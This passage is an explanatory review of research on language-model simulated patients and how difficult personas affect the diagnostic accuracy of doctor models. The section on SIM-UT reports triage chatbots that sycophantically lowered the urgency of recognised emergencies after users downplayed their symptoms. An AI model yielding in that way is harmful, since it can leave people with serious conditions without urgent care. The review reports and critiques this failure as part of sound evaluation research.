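3. For each claim, a search program finds the five closest terms in an index built from the medical vocabularies. The index marks the terms that belong to this patient's record and lists related facts, such as a drug's class and the conditions it treats.
4. The model compares each claim with those terms and with the full record. It passes a claim that matches the record, one that connects to the record through a related fact, or one too vague to verify, such as "I feel weird". It labels anything else a fabrication.
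5. If the reply contains a fabrication, the model writes a new one, with a note on what was wrong. After two failed attempts, the patient gives a stock answer that adds no medical information.

The model also checks that the patient's age, sex and occupation stay the same, that the reply does not contradict earlier ones, and that any omitted symptom fits the assigned noise.

For example, a patient's record lists chest pain and metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, and the patient says, "My chest feels heavy, and I take my blood pressure pill." A simple word match would reject both claims, but this check accepts them. The closest term for the heavy chest is "tightness in chest", which the index links to the chest pain in the record. The closest term for the pill is "antihypertensive therapy", which is not in the record, but the search also finds metoprolol, which is in the record and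 matches the patient's description.

The same patient then says, "I also take my diabetes pill every morning." The closest matching terms are metformin, a diabetes drug, and "antidiabetic medication". Neither is in the record, no drug in the record belongs to the same class, and the patient does not have diabetes. The model rejects the claim and tries again, using the patient's actual list of medicines.

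### How much the check helps

Mansouri and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions. With no check, the hallucination rate (how often the simulated patient invented facts) was 24.2 per cent. A check that used only a prompt, without the medical vocabularies, reduced it to 17.8 per cent, and the full system reduced it to 6.7 per cent. Realism fell slightly, from 4.18 out of 5 to 4.11 and then 4.05, which is a good trade-off for a test of doctor models.

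It is less clear whether the 6.7 per cent is a share of responses or of conversations. Mansouri and colleagues describe the hallucination rate as a share of responses but report the matching success rate as a share of conversations. If 6.7 per cent of conversations contain an invented fact, a researcher could find and discard them. If 6.7 per cent of responses do, and the errors occur independently, about half of all conversations with ten patient replies would contain at least one. For the full system, the figure seems more likely to be a share of conversations, because the two clinicians who read 300 transcripts found no invented symptoms or other conflicts with the record in 93.3 per cent of them.

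The clinicians also labelled 200 individual claims. Against these labels, the verifier caught 71 of 79 fabrications and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 true claims. The eight fabrications it missed shared a drug class or a body site with something in the patient's record. These may be the most damaging kind, because a second, invented chest symptom in a patient with real chest pain is more believable than a diabetes pill unrelated to anything in the record.

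The verifier also suits some personas better than others. Its rules pass a claim that matches an item in the record and don't separately require the severity or timing to match. An overanxious patient who invents tingling legs should fail the check. An overly positive patient who calls severe chest pain "a bit of tightness" would probably pass, since chest pain is in the record. The verifier accepted the earlier example of a patient who changed the onset of chest pain from three days ago to "maybe last week".

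VeriSim's sample record has no field for family history. In one published conversation, a woman having a panic attack tells the doctor that her mother had a heart attack at 60. The case summary printed with the conversation does not mention the mother, so a reader can't tell whether this detail came from the original case or from the model.

### Accuracy under a difficult persona

Kyung and colleagues checked the accuracy of PatientSim's replies only after the conversation, using 52 case records. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the patient's informative sentences, matched them to items in the record and labelled each one consistent or contradictory. For Llama 3.3 70B, the most accurate of the eight models, 31 of 1,654 sentences (1.9 per cent) contradicted the record. Some of those contradictions were arguable. For example, a symptom that began two weeks ago may still have begun "suddenly".

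Kyung and colleagues gave all the patients in this test a neutral personality, good recall and intermediate English to keep the persona from affecting the measurement. The 1.9 per cent figure therefore applies to the patients with the least reason to depart from the record. The figure for overanxious or overly positive patients, whom the prompt allows to distort the facts, is unknown.

A further test of VeriSim suggests that a simulator would make more factual errors when playing a difficult patient. Mansouri and colleagues raised the severity of the communication noise and measured the share of the patient's utterances that stayed faithful to the record. Even with the verifier running, the share fell from 99.6 per cent with no noise to 95.1 per cent at level 1 and 93.3 per cent at level 3. Most of the loss came at the first, mild level. VeriSim's noise differs from PatientSim's personalities,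 so these figures can't be applied directly to PatientSim, but they are a reason not to assume that a simulator is as accurate with a difficult patient as with a neutral one.

A persona need not make the simulator less accurate, however. *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained doctor models to ask better questions and tested several simulated patients. With Qwen3-32B as the patient, a judge model found 92.4 per cent of 500 replies factually supported. Adding a fact-checker that sent bad replies back for rewriting raised this to 97.2 per cent. Giving the patient a personality instead raised it to 94.4 per cent, a gain of ten replies that could easily be chance. The personalities, taken from the popular Myers-Briggs scheme, changed how wordy or certain the patient sounded, while the prompt still tied the answers to the facts. Accuracy is probably at greater risk from personas whose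 rules call for distortion, such as PatientSim's anxious and cheerful patients. The human check in *ProMed* covered only 50 replies, all from a different patient model with neither a fact-checker nor a personality.

PatientSim also allows more invention than VeriSim does. About 39 per cent of the informative sentences from Llama 3.3 70B included details not in the record, such as how often the patient takes a listed medicine. Kyung and colleagues permit this because no record can answer every question. Clinicians rated the additions 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility, but a plausible detail can still point towards the wrong disease. The details may also change from one conversation to the next, so two doctor models given the same case record might not face quite the same patient.

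### When the patient knows the diagnosis

PatientSim includes the diagnosis in the simulated patient's prompt and relies on an instruction not to reveal it. Such an instruction may not be enough. In *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, Harada (2026) had GPT-4o mini play patients in five invented Japanese cases, with instructions to withhold certain items such as the diagnosis and test results. Across 100 ordinary conversations of ten questions each, the patient never left its role and scored 0.947 out of 1 for fidelity to the case, but it revealed an average of 0.60 forbidden items per conversation.

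Harada does not report how many of these were diagnoses. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model, so the rate may not apply to current ones. But the study shows that a simulated patient can leak information even when its role fidelity and factual accuracy are both high. A leaked diagnosis would raise the doctor model's score even though the model had not worked it out. PatientSim's clinicians scored the simulated patients on six criteria, none of which covers leaks.

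VeriSim's design is safer in principle because Mansouri and colleagues give the diagnosis only to the verifier, which can then catch a leak. Evaluators also answer a question about whether the patient revealed it. However, the published prompt partly undoes this protection because it instructs the patient model never to use a term represented by a placeholder for the name of the diagnosis. If the software fills in the placeholder, the patient model receives the diagnosis.

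### Checking the judge against clinicians

Most of the scores above come from judge models, so they are only as good as the judges. To check theirs, Kyung and colleagues had four general practitioners interview 108 simulated patients and score each one from 1 to 4 on points such as personality and realism. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the same transcripts on the same scale. They measured agreement with two statistics by Kilem Gwet, AC1 and AC2, which share one formula:

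(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

AC1 counts only exact matches as agreement, so it treats ratings of 3 and 4 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 4. AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. On realism, AC1 was 0.321 and AC2 was 0.884, so Gemini looks like a poor substitute for a clinician if judged by AC1 but a very good one if judged by AC2.

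An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the clinicians give all 100 conversations a 4, while the judge model gives half of them a 4 and half a 3. AC1 is then about 0.43. Quadratic weights, a common choice, count a one-point miss as eight-ninths of a match, which makes AC2 about 0.91. If the judge model gave every conversation a 3, it would never agree with the clinicians, but AC2 would still be 0.79.

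Kyung and colleagues reasonably prefer AC2 because the scores are ordered, but which statistic matters more depends on the use. AC2 is adequate for spotting a simulator that fails badly. But researchers often compare simulators whose realism scores differ by only a few tenths of a point, such as the eight models in PatientSim, which ranged from 3.16 to 3.37. A judge that is often off by a whole point can't reliably rank them.

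For personality, AC1 was 0.897 and AC2 was 0.957, so the choice between them hardly matters. This high agreement between Gemini and the clinicians supports the role-fidelity scores. However, the clinicians interviewed only Llama 3.3 70B, which played nearly every role well, so the agreement mostly shows that Gemini can recognise a good performance. Nobody compared Gemini with clinicians on poor performances, such as that of Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 1.71 for distrust.

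Mansouri and colleagues used different statistics again. Their judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the two clinicians on whether the patient kept to the facts almost as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.87 against 0.91). For realism they report a correlation of 0.78, which can't be compared with PatientSim's 0.321 or 0.884 because a correlation measures only whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. It would be just as high if the judge marked every conversation a full point lower.

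Agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake. In MedDialBench, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro agreed closely on whether a diagnosis was correct (kappa 0.882). They agreed much less on whether false information from the patient had caused a wrong diagnosis (kappa 0.469), and Luo and colleagues treat that measure as exploratory.

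## How much difficult personas lower diagnostic accuracy

The most direct way to measure a difficult patient's effect on diagnosis is to count how often the doctor still gets it right. Kyung and colleagues did this with 108 patients simulated by Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different case record and a randomly assigned persona. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, interviewed all 108 and listed its five most likely diagnoses for each. Four clinicians divided the same patients among themselves and listed up to three diagnoses for each. A list counted as correct if it included the true diagnosis or a more specific form of it.

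### Accuracy by personality in PatientSim

The published results are proportions. The counts in brackets are inferred from them.

| Personality | GPT-4o mini: accuracy | GPT-4o mini: average turns | Clinicians: accuracy | Clinicians: average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.71 (17 of 24) | 15.8 | 0.83 (20 of 24) | 21.2 |
| Distrustful | 0.65 (11 of 17) | 15.5 | 0.71 (12 of 17) | 17.8 |
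| Impatient | 0.59 (10 of 17) | 13.3 | 0.76 (13 of 17) | 18.9 |
| Overanxious | 0.94 (16 of 17) | 13.8 | 0.88 (15 of 17) | 16.3 |
| Overly positive | 0.38 (6 of 16) | 13.6 | 0.69 (11 of 16) | 20.3 |
| Verbose | 0.59 (10 of 17) | 10.7 | 0.71 (12 of 17) | 13.4 |

GPT-4o mini scored lowest with overly positive patients, 33 points below its score with neutral ones, and highest with overanxious patients, 23 points above its neutral score. The clinicians' scores varied less, but were also highest with overanxious patients and lowest with overly positive ones. Kyung and colleagues think the overly positive patients played down their symptoms, which led the model to less serious diagnoses.

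On average, the four difficult personas lowered accuracy by about seven points for both the model and the clinicians, close to the ten points that doctors lost on the Rotterdam vignettes. But the model's average combines a large loss with cheerful patients and a large gain with anxious ones.

The clinicians correctly diagnosed 83 of the 108 patients, and the model correctly diagnosed 70. This gap probably understates the clinicians' lead, because they could name only three diagnoses per patient and the model could name five. The model did better only with overanxious patients, by one patient, and its two extra guesses could easily explain that difference.

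Kyung and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini as the doctor because it drew out more of the case record than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B did. They did not report information coverage by personality, so it is unclear whether the model failed to elicit the cheerful patients' symptoms or elicited them but gave them too little weight.

### What 108 consultations can show

The counts in the table matter because the groups are small. Kyung and colleagues spread the personas roughly evenly, so each personality has 16 or 17 patients. The neutral group has 24, apparently because it also includes the eight highly confused patients, who all have a neutral personality. The proportions fit these group sizes. For example, 6 of 16 rounds to 0.38, while no whole number out of 17 does.

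The inferred counts add up to 70 correct diagnoses for the model and 83 for the clinicians. These totals match the accuracy that Kyung and colleagues report separately for the 8 confused patients (0.62 for the model and 0.88 for the clinicians) and the 100 others (0.65 and 0.76), which gives 5 + 65 = 70 correct diagnoses for the model and 7 + 76 = 83 for the clinicians.

With so few patients, even the largest drop is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 18 to 61 per cent with overly positive patients and from about 51 to 85 per cent with neutral ones. If personality made no difference, the probability (p) of a split at least as unlikely as 6 of 16 against 17 of 24 would be 0.053 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. That is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Without the confused patients, the split is 6 of 16 against 12 of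 16, and p rises to 0.07.

The smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. If the model had done as well with impatient patients as with neutral ones, it would have diagnosed about 12 of the 17 correctly instead of 10. With distrustful patients, it would have made one more correct diagnosis.

The contrast between the two extremes, 6 of 16 overly positive patients against 16 of 17 overanxious ones, is much stronger (p ≈ 0.0008). Picking the most extreme of the 15 possible pairs among six personalities exaggerates its significance, but multiplying p by 15 to correct for this still gives only about 0.01. Personality therefore probably affected the model's accuracy, although the data can't establish that any one difficult persona lowers accuracy compared with a neutral patient.

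The comparison with clinicians is also uncertain. Of the same 16 overly positive patients, the clinicians diagnosed 11 correctly and the model six. The published figures do not show which patients each got right. Even if the clinicians correctly diagnosed all six of the patients the model did, which would be the strongest case for a difference, a paired test gives p = 0.06.

The cheerful patients may also have had harder cases, since every patient had a different case record, and more careful statistics can't fix this. Kyung and colleagues used five diseases: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, bowel obstruction and stroke. A group of 16 would contain about three patients with each, so a few extra patients with a disease that is hard to recognise from the history could move the score by 10 or 20 points.

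### Invented, withheld and garbled information

Luo and colleagues avoided the problem of unmatched cases by giving every doctor model every case under every condition. For MedDialBench, they started with 107 cases written for practical medical examinations and kept the 85 that at least one model could diagnose by questioning a cooperative patient. They ran each case in 17 configurations: one cooperative baseline, ten with a single difficult behaviour and six with two behaviours at once. The five doctor models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, all current when the paper appeared in April 2026. There were 7,225 conversations in total. In each, the doctor model could ask questions for up to 20 turns and then had to name one diagnosis.

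With cooperative patients, the five models averaged 78.8 per cent. The table shows how far each behaviour moved that average.

| What the patient does | Moderate level | Change in points | Extreme level | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an inconsistent or false account | Occasional contradiction | −3.1 | Fabricating | −22.4 |
| Misunderstands or denies the illness | Partial understanding | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
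| Holds back facts | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
| Resists the doctor's questions | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |
| Expresses things badly | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |

Fabricated information lowered accuracy by far the most, by 1.7 to 3.4 times as many points as withholding did, depending on the model. Garbled expression did not lower accuracy on average. Incoherent patients talked at length and revealed slightly more of the relevant facts than cooperative ones did, which gave the doctor models more information. Luo and colleagues note that they did not test patients who were both incoherent and brief.

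The researchers compared each behaviour with the baseline using McNemar's test, which uses only the cases whose result changed between the two conditions. Fabricating was the only behaviour that significantly lowered accuracy for all five models. Among the other 45 combinations of model and behaviour, seven drops were significant, five of them for DeepSeek V3.2. Chance alone would produce about two. The averages suggest that denial, withholding and resistance lower accuracy somewhat, but the evidence is weak for most individual models.

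Information coverage helps explain why fabricating lowered accuracy more than withholding did. When patients fabricated, coverage fell by only 6 points, but accuracy fell by 22. When they withheld facts, coverage fell by about 8 points and accuracy by 10. The models got nearly as many true facts from fabricating patients as from cooperative ones, but the false statements led to wrong diagnoses.

Luo and colleagues' case selection could exaggerate all the drops in accuracy. If the baseline comes from the same conversations used to select cases, some cases were included because a model guessed right, and accuracy would fall on a second attempt with any kind of patient. The effect is probably small, because vague and incoherent patients also required new conversations and did not lower average accuracy.

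A more serious problem is that there is no common scale for comparing the severity of fabricating and withholding. A fabricating patient may report symptoms that point to a particular wrong disease, whereas a withholding patient reveals the hidden facts if the doctor asks in the right way. The ranking might have been different if the withholding patient had never revealed the decisive symptom. The results show only that these fabrication scripts were harder than these withholding scripts.

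Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning can recover withheld facts but can't make up for false ones. Their evidence that it can recover withheld facts is reasonable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked fewer questions than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, averaging 9 to 11 turns with cooperative patients compared with 17 to 18. When patients both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, coverage fell by 16 to 18 points for the models that asked fewer questions and by 12 to 14 for those that asked more.

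A specific question sometimes protects a model from false information, even though a longer interview may not. In one case, four models mistook a dangerous drug reaction for meningitis, but Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medicines, learned that the patient was taking the antipsychotic haloperidol and made the right diagnosis.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model with cooperative patients, at 90.6 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 60.0 per cent when patients fabricated information, below GPT-5.4's 63.5 per cent. Gemini was the only model run with extended reasoning turned on, and this did not prevent the drop.

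### When two behaviours combine

A real patient may hide some facts and invent others, and the combined effect could be worse than the separate effects suggest. To test this, Luo and colleagues calculated a ratio of observed to expected accuracy:

(accuracy with both behaviours × baseline accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the first × accuracy with the second)

The models' average accuracy was 78.8 per cent at baseline, 56.5 per cent when patients fabricated information, 68.9 per cent when they withheld it and 40.2 per cent when they did both. Fabricating alone left 72 per cent of the baseline accuracy (56.5 ÷ 78.8), and withholding alone left 87 per cent (68.9 ÷ 78.8). If the two effects were independent, together they would leave about 63 per cent of the baseline accuracy (72 per cent of 87 per cent), or 49.4 per cent of cases diagnosed correctly. The observed accuracy was only 0.81 times that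 figure (40.2 ÷ 49.4), so the combination did more damage than expected. Adding the two losses instead predicts an accuracy of 46.5 per cent, which is also higher than the models achieved.

In a case of positional vertigo, for example, all five models made the correct diagnosis when the patient only fabricated and when he only withheld information. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. He exaggerated how long the dizziness lasted, and because he also hid what set it off, nothing in his account corrected the exaggeration. Qwen 3.5 Plus got the diagnosis right by asking whether the episode began just after he changed position, such as rolling over in bed.

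Fabrication also lowered accuracy more than the separate effects predict when it was combined with incoherence (ratio 0.70) or denial (0.78). Incoherence did no harm alone, but it lowered accuracy from 56.5 to 40.9 per cent when the patient was also fabricating. The three pairs without fabrication had ratios between 0.97 and 1.09, so their combined effects were about what the separate effects predict.

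These ratios are averages, and Luo and colleagues overstate how consistent they are across models. They say that every pair that includes fabrication falls below 1, but their accuracy figures for fabricating plus withholding give ratios of about 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each accuracy figure comes from one conversation per case, and one case changes accuracy by 1.2 points, so a single model's ratio is much less reliable than the average.

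### Communication noise in older models

In VeriSim, the patients struggle to communicate but are not supposed to invent anything. Mansouri and colleagues used 300 case records, some synthetic and some from a real emergency department, and gave each patient two of six kinds of communication noise. Seven models with publicly available weights each took the history and named one diagnosis.

| Doctor model | Year | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) | Drop in points |
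|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2024 | 84.5 | 69.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2024 | 82.1 | 65.5 | 16.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 2024 | 79.2 | 63.1 | 16.1 |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 2023 | 78.4 | 62.8 | 15.6 |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 2024 | 64.2 | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 61.8 | 40.2 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 58.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 |

Every model lost 15 to 25 points of accuracy, and the conversations became 34 to 55 per cent longer. The small models lost about 1.4 times as much as the large ones. Further training on medical text made little difference. BioMistral-7B, a medical version of Mistral-7B, lost only two points less than the original. Mansouri and colleagues suggest that medical textbooks and papers contain few examples of how patients talk, which would explain why the training helped so little.

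These drops are better supported than PatientSim's because they come from many more cases, each tested with and without noise. The scoring method doesn't explain the drops. When Mansouri and colleagues tried stricter and looser rules for matching a diagnosis to the true one, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy changed by several points, but the drop with noise stayed between 14.9 and 15.3 points.

They also sorted the diagnostic failures by cause:

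- **Misdirection (43.6 per cent):** the patient's digressions or emotions led the model towards the wrong disease. For example, a patient with pneumonia rambles about a family trip, and the model starts to look for infections caught while travelling.
- **Ambiguous language (38.2 per cent):** the model did not clarify an everyday expression, such as "sugar problems" for type 2 diabetes.
- **Premature diagnosis (18.2 per cent):** the model settled on an answer before it had asked enough, particularly when the patient was withholding important symptoms.

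The categories of failure overlap. In one published conversation, a 21-year-old man with a new HIV infection is terrified of cancer and too embarrassed to discuss some of his sores. The doctor model diagnoses infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). Mansouri and colleagues class this as misdirection, but they also describe the hidden sores as the key sign of HIV, so it could equally count as a premature diagnosis. Noise also doesn't account for every failure. The models misdiagnosed between 15 and 42 per cent of patients without noise, and would presumably have got many of those cases wrong with or without it.

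Each additional kind of noise had a smaller effect. For Qwen-2.5-72B, one kind lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, two by 15.3 and three by 18.0. If each kind had removed the same share of the remaining accuracy as the first, three would have lowered it by about 26 points. In MedDialBench, by contrast, patients' false statements did more damage when combined with other behaviours. One possible reason for the difference is that VeriSim's verifier blocks most invented facts. The different kinds of noise may then obscure the same true facts, so each added kind hides less new information.

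### When the doctor model can decline to diagnose

The three studies so far treat every consultation as ending in a diagnosis, but in *MoBayes* the doctor model may also decline to give one. The researchers compared a language model working alone with their own system, in which a language model handles only the conversation and a separate statistical program chooses the questions and updates the probability of each disease. They tested both on 50 synthetic cases with five versions of PatientSim's patients, played by GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2026.

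The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients out of 50:

| Patient | Language model alone: diagnoses given | Language model alone: correct | MoBayes system: diagnoses given | MoBayes system: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (cooperative) | 39 | 25 | 48 | 39 |
| Overanxious | 20 | 16 | 48 | 38 |
| Distrustful | 18 | 16 | 48 | 42 |
| Dazed | 24 | 12 | 48 | 34 |
| Verbose | 32 | 18 | 50 | 36 |

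The language model correctly diagnosed 16 of 50 distrustful patients, compared with 25 of 50 plain ones. It seems to have become much more cautious with difficult patients. It gave only 18 diagnoses to distrustful patients, but 16 of them (89 per cent) were right, compared with 64 per cent for plain patients. Distrust therefore appears to improve accuracy if only the diagnoses it gave are counted. Declining to diagnose leaves the patient without an answer, though it may be the right decision when the patient won't answer questions.

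This comparison may mix two models. The lone language model is GPT-5.4 in the paper's main text but the smaller GPT-5.4-nano in the appendix that describes the experiment. The figures for plain patients are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for GPT-5.4. If the other four rows come from GPT-5.4-nano, the table compares a large model's results on plain patients with a small model's results on difficult ones.

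That could account for much of the apparent caution. In a separate test in the same paper, also with plain patients, GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in 86 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-nano in only 36 per cent. The drop between plain and difficult patients is therefore weak evidence about the effect of personas. Comparisons among the four difficult patients are more reliable, and of these the dazed patient was the hardest for the lone model. This patient combines confusion, poor recall and basic English, so the test cannot show which trait was responsible.

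The MoBayes system's results don't have this problem and varied much less, from 34 correct diagnoses with dazed patients to 42 with distrustful ones. This suggests that a fixed method of choosing questions and weighing the answers can protect accuracy when patients are difficult. The test favoured the system, though, because the system took its disease statistics from more than a million records in the same synthetic collection as the test cases. When the researchers replaced those statistics with estimates from GPT-5.4 and used only plain patients, the system and GPT-5.4 alone performed about equally well.

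### Why the studies disagree about the worst behaviour

Diagnostic accuracy is lowest with the overly positive patient in PatientSim, the fabricating patient in MedDialBench and the dazed patient in MoBayes. VeriSim's main experiment can't provide a ranking because each patient has two kinds of noise. Chance may account for some of the disagreement, particularly in PatientSim, but the studies also measure different things.

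| Study | Doctor models | Can the patient invent symptoms? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyung and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (2024) | The prompt allows distortion without a clear limit | The true diagnosis is among five |
| Luo and colleagues | Five leading models (current in April 2026) | Yes, when the script calls for fabrication | A single correct diagnosis |
| Mansouri and colleagues | Seven open-weight models (2023 and 2024) | No, and a verifier blocks most inventions | A single correct diagnosis |
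| *MoBayes* | GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-nano (2026) | The overanxious patient adds false symptoms | A single correct diagnosis, with the option to decline |

The choice of cases probably explains why anxious patients seem easy to diagnose in PatientSim. All five of its diseases can be serious, and the hospital admitted 164 of the 170 real patients behind the case records. Exaggerating symptoms therefore points the doctor towards the right diagnosis, whereas playing them down is misleading. If the patients had pulled muscles and indigestion instead, the anxious ones might well be harder to diagnose than those who played down their symptoms. The cases in *MoBayes* range from allergic sinusitis to a collapsed lung, and its overanxious patients gave the language model no such advantage when it worked alone.

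PatientSim also scores diagnoses more leniently than MedDialBench. It allowed GPT-4o mini five guesses, so the model could list a heart attack alongside four harmless explanations and still be marked correct. If a false symptom moves the true diagnosis from first place to third, the answer still counts as correct in PatientSim but not in MedDialBench. PatientSim may therefore underestimate how much anxious patients lower accuracy by adding false symptoms.

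Personas with similar labels can also behave differently. MedDialBench's closest equivalent to an overly positive patient is one in complete denial, which lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, compared with 33 for PatientSim's overly positive patients. The gap could be due to differences in the scripts or cases, or to the MedDialBench models being about two years newer. It could also be due to chance, since PatientSim had only 16 overly positive patients.

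These studies don't show whether newer models still struggle with overly positive patients, because the two that tested models from 2026 did not include that persona. The largest drop for any of the four personas therefore comes from a single run of a small model from 2024. Newer models may well diagnose these patients more accurately, but they could still lose as many points from their baseline, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest baseline in MedDialBench and also the largest drop when patients fabricated.

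### Designing a better comparison

The most useful change would be to run every case with every persona, as Luo and colleagues did with their behaviours. Kyung and colleagues found a 12-point drop for impatient patients, from 0.71 to 0.59. With different cases for each persona, a study would need about 240 consultations per persona to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of that size, whereas PatientSim had 17. If both personas were tested on the same cases, and the result changed in one case out of five, about 110 cases would be enough. Using the same cases also ensures that one persona doesn't get the harder illnesses.

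Each pairing of case and persona also needs several runs, because the patient and the doctor are both language models and their wording can vary each time. A doctor model may ask about arm pain in one conversation but not in the next. MedDialBench has only one conversation for each combination of case, behaviour and model. When a diagnosis changes from right to wrong, the patient's behaviour may be the cause, or the model might have failed on a second attempt even with a cooperative patient. Repeating the baseline conversations with cooperative patients would show how often that happens.

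Of these four studies, only PatientSim has a human baseline, which helps show whether a model misses diagnoses because it is weak or because the simulated patients reveal too little. The model correctly diagnosed 6 of the 16 overly positive patients. Clinicians diagnosed 11, so a doctor could still get enough information from most of these patients to identify the disease. A fair comparison would allow the clinicians and the model the same number of diagnoses.

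Researchers should also test each behaviour alone, since a persona such as the distrustful patient combines several, and then test the combinations that make up the persona, using the same cases throughout. The combinations matter because in MedDialBench, incoherence had an effect only when the patient was also fabricating.

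## The overly positive patient

In PatientSim, GPT-4o mini lost more accuracy with the overly positive patient than with any other persona, although this patient is pleasant and answers every question. The harm builds up over several turns, as it did with the 61-year-old man who mistook his heart attack for indigestion.

### How a cheerful description lowers the urgency

The patient opens with "Touch of indigestion, I think", so the doctor model starts its differential diagnosis with acid reflux. When asked, he rates the discomfort two out of ten, and the model treats it as mild. The model then asks whether the pain goes anywhere else, and he mentions a stiff arm and yesterday's gardening. Reflux and a strained muscle now explain everything he has said, so the model has little reason to ask about sweating. It stops considering a heart attack and suggests an antacid, with a visit to his own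 doctor if the discomfort lasts the week. The model's questions are reasonable, but it mistakenly treats his opinion of the symptom as a measurement of it.

*SIM-UT* (2026) tested the last step, giving advice, in triage chatbots, which tell people how urgently they need care. The chatbots ran on ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma, an open model with medical training. They correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, reduced fetal movements and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the simulated user then played down the symptoms without adding any clinical facts, the chatbots lowered the urgency in the next turn and closed the conversation. In a deployment in Kenya, the original urgency was kept in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. These failures look like sycophancy rather than a lack of information, because the chatbots had already identified the emergency.

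After the developers revised the system, the versions based on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept the urgency high in every scenario. New prompt instructions alone were not enough, because some failures came from the software that routes messages around the model. However, the test had only nine scenarios, and a chatbot that never lowers its urgency would pass all of them. A fairer test would include users who have a good reason to change their story, such as having mistyped a temperature.

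The first step, the opening complaint, may matter even more. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, longer and longer portions of conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, and had them rate the urgency on a five-level scale at each point. Deleting the first four utterances, which contain the main complaint, changed the models' agreement with the correct level through the end of the conversation, while deleting later utterances made almost no difference. The models could identify danger signs in the later turns when asked to, but their ratings did not improve.

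In another test on 50 conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a rating. The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models. Their weighted kappa with the correct level was between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model reached 0.30.

None of the patients in that study had instructions to play down their symptoms, so it doesn't measure the effect of a cheerful opening. But if a model's rating depends mainly on the opening complaint, the model may misjudge a patient who opens with "touch of indigestion", even after further questions. Later turns can change a model's advice, as a late remark did in *SIM-UT*, without making it more accurate. Srirag and colleagues also found that the four open-weight models gave the correct level a *lower* probability as the conversation went on.

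PatientSim can't show this loss of urgency, because its doctor model ends with a list of diagnoses and doesn't advise how soon to seek care. Urgency is also hard to score. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same four emergency vignettes through six models in different formats. The models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17 per cent of answers when a structured prompt required them to choose one of four letters. For patient-style messages, the figure was 50 per cent when they answered in free text and 21 per cent when they had to choose a letter. Every free-text "failure" was advice to be seen the same day, which was scored as care within 24 to 48 hours. Researchers who compare a cheerful patient with a neutral one therefore need to use the same answer format for both.

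In 60 per cent of the free-text answers, the models made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. This is sensible when the patient is cooperative, but advice such as "go to hospital if the pain gets bad" leaves the decision to the patient, and an overly positive one may have just called his heart attack indigestion.

### Questions that get past a cheerful answer

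Kyung and colleagues instruct their doctor model to ask about a symptom's severity, along with its onset, location, duration and other standard features. The overly positive patient is most likely to give a misleading answer when asked directly about severity, because the question calls for his opinion and he is scripted to give a rosy one. A question about events, such as "What could you do last week that you can't do now?", might bring out that he had to stop halfway up the stairs this morning, even if he blames his age.

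It also helps to ask how bad the symptom was at its worst. Kyung and colleagues found that the largest group of statements contradicting the case records concerned pain, often in patients with a recorded pain score of 0. In some cases, pain had brought the patient to hospital but had eased by the time staff recorded the score, so the patient could truthfully say "no pain" and still mislead the doctor.

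The doctor model should ask about danger signs one at a time. "Any other symptoms?" lets the man answer "No, I'm fine." If the model asks separately about sweating, breathlessness and nausea, he has to play down or deny each one. Under PatientSim's rules, the patient describes symptoms as mild or temporary, so a direct question may well get a softened yes, such as "A bit sweaty, but it's warm in here." That answer still reveals the sweating, provided the doctor model doesn't dismiss it as an effect of the heat.

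The reason for seeking help can be revealing too. PatientSim gives the doctor model each patient's means of transport to the emergency department, and 74 of the 170 patients behind its records came by ambulance. If a patient calls the problem trivial but arrived by ambulance, the doctor can ask about the contradiction. A chatbot consulted at home doesn't have this clue, but the man mentioned that his wife was worried, so the chatbot could ask what she had noticed.

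Finally, a chatbot needs to keep its safety advice equally firm whatever the patient's tone. A patient who has had chest pressure for forty minutes, with pain in the arm, needs an ambulance however relaxed he sounds. When the advice is conditional, the conditions should be things the patient can observe, such as having to stop on the stairs, because a cheerful patient can always decide that the pain isn't "bad" yet.

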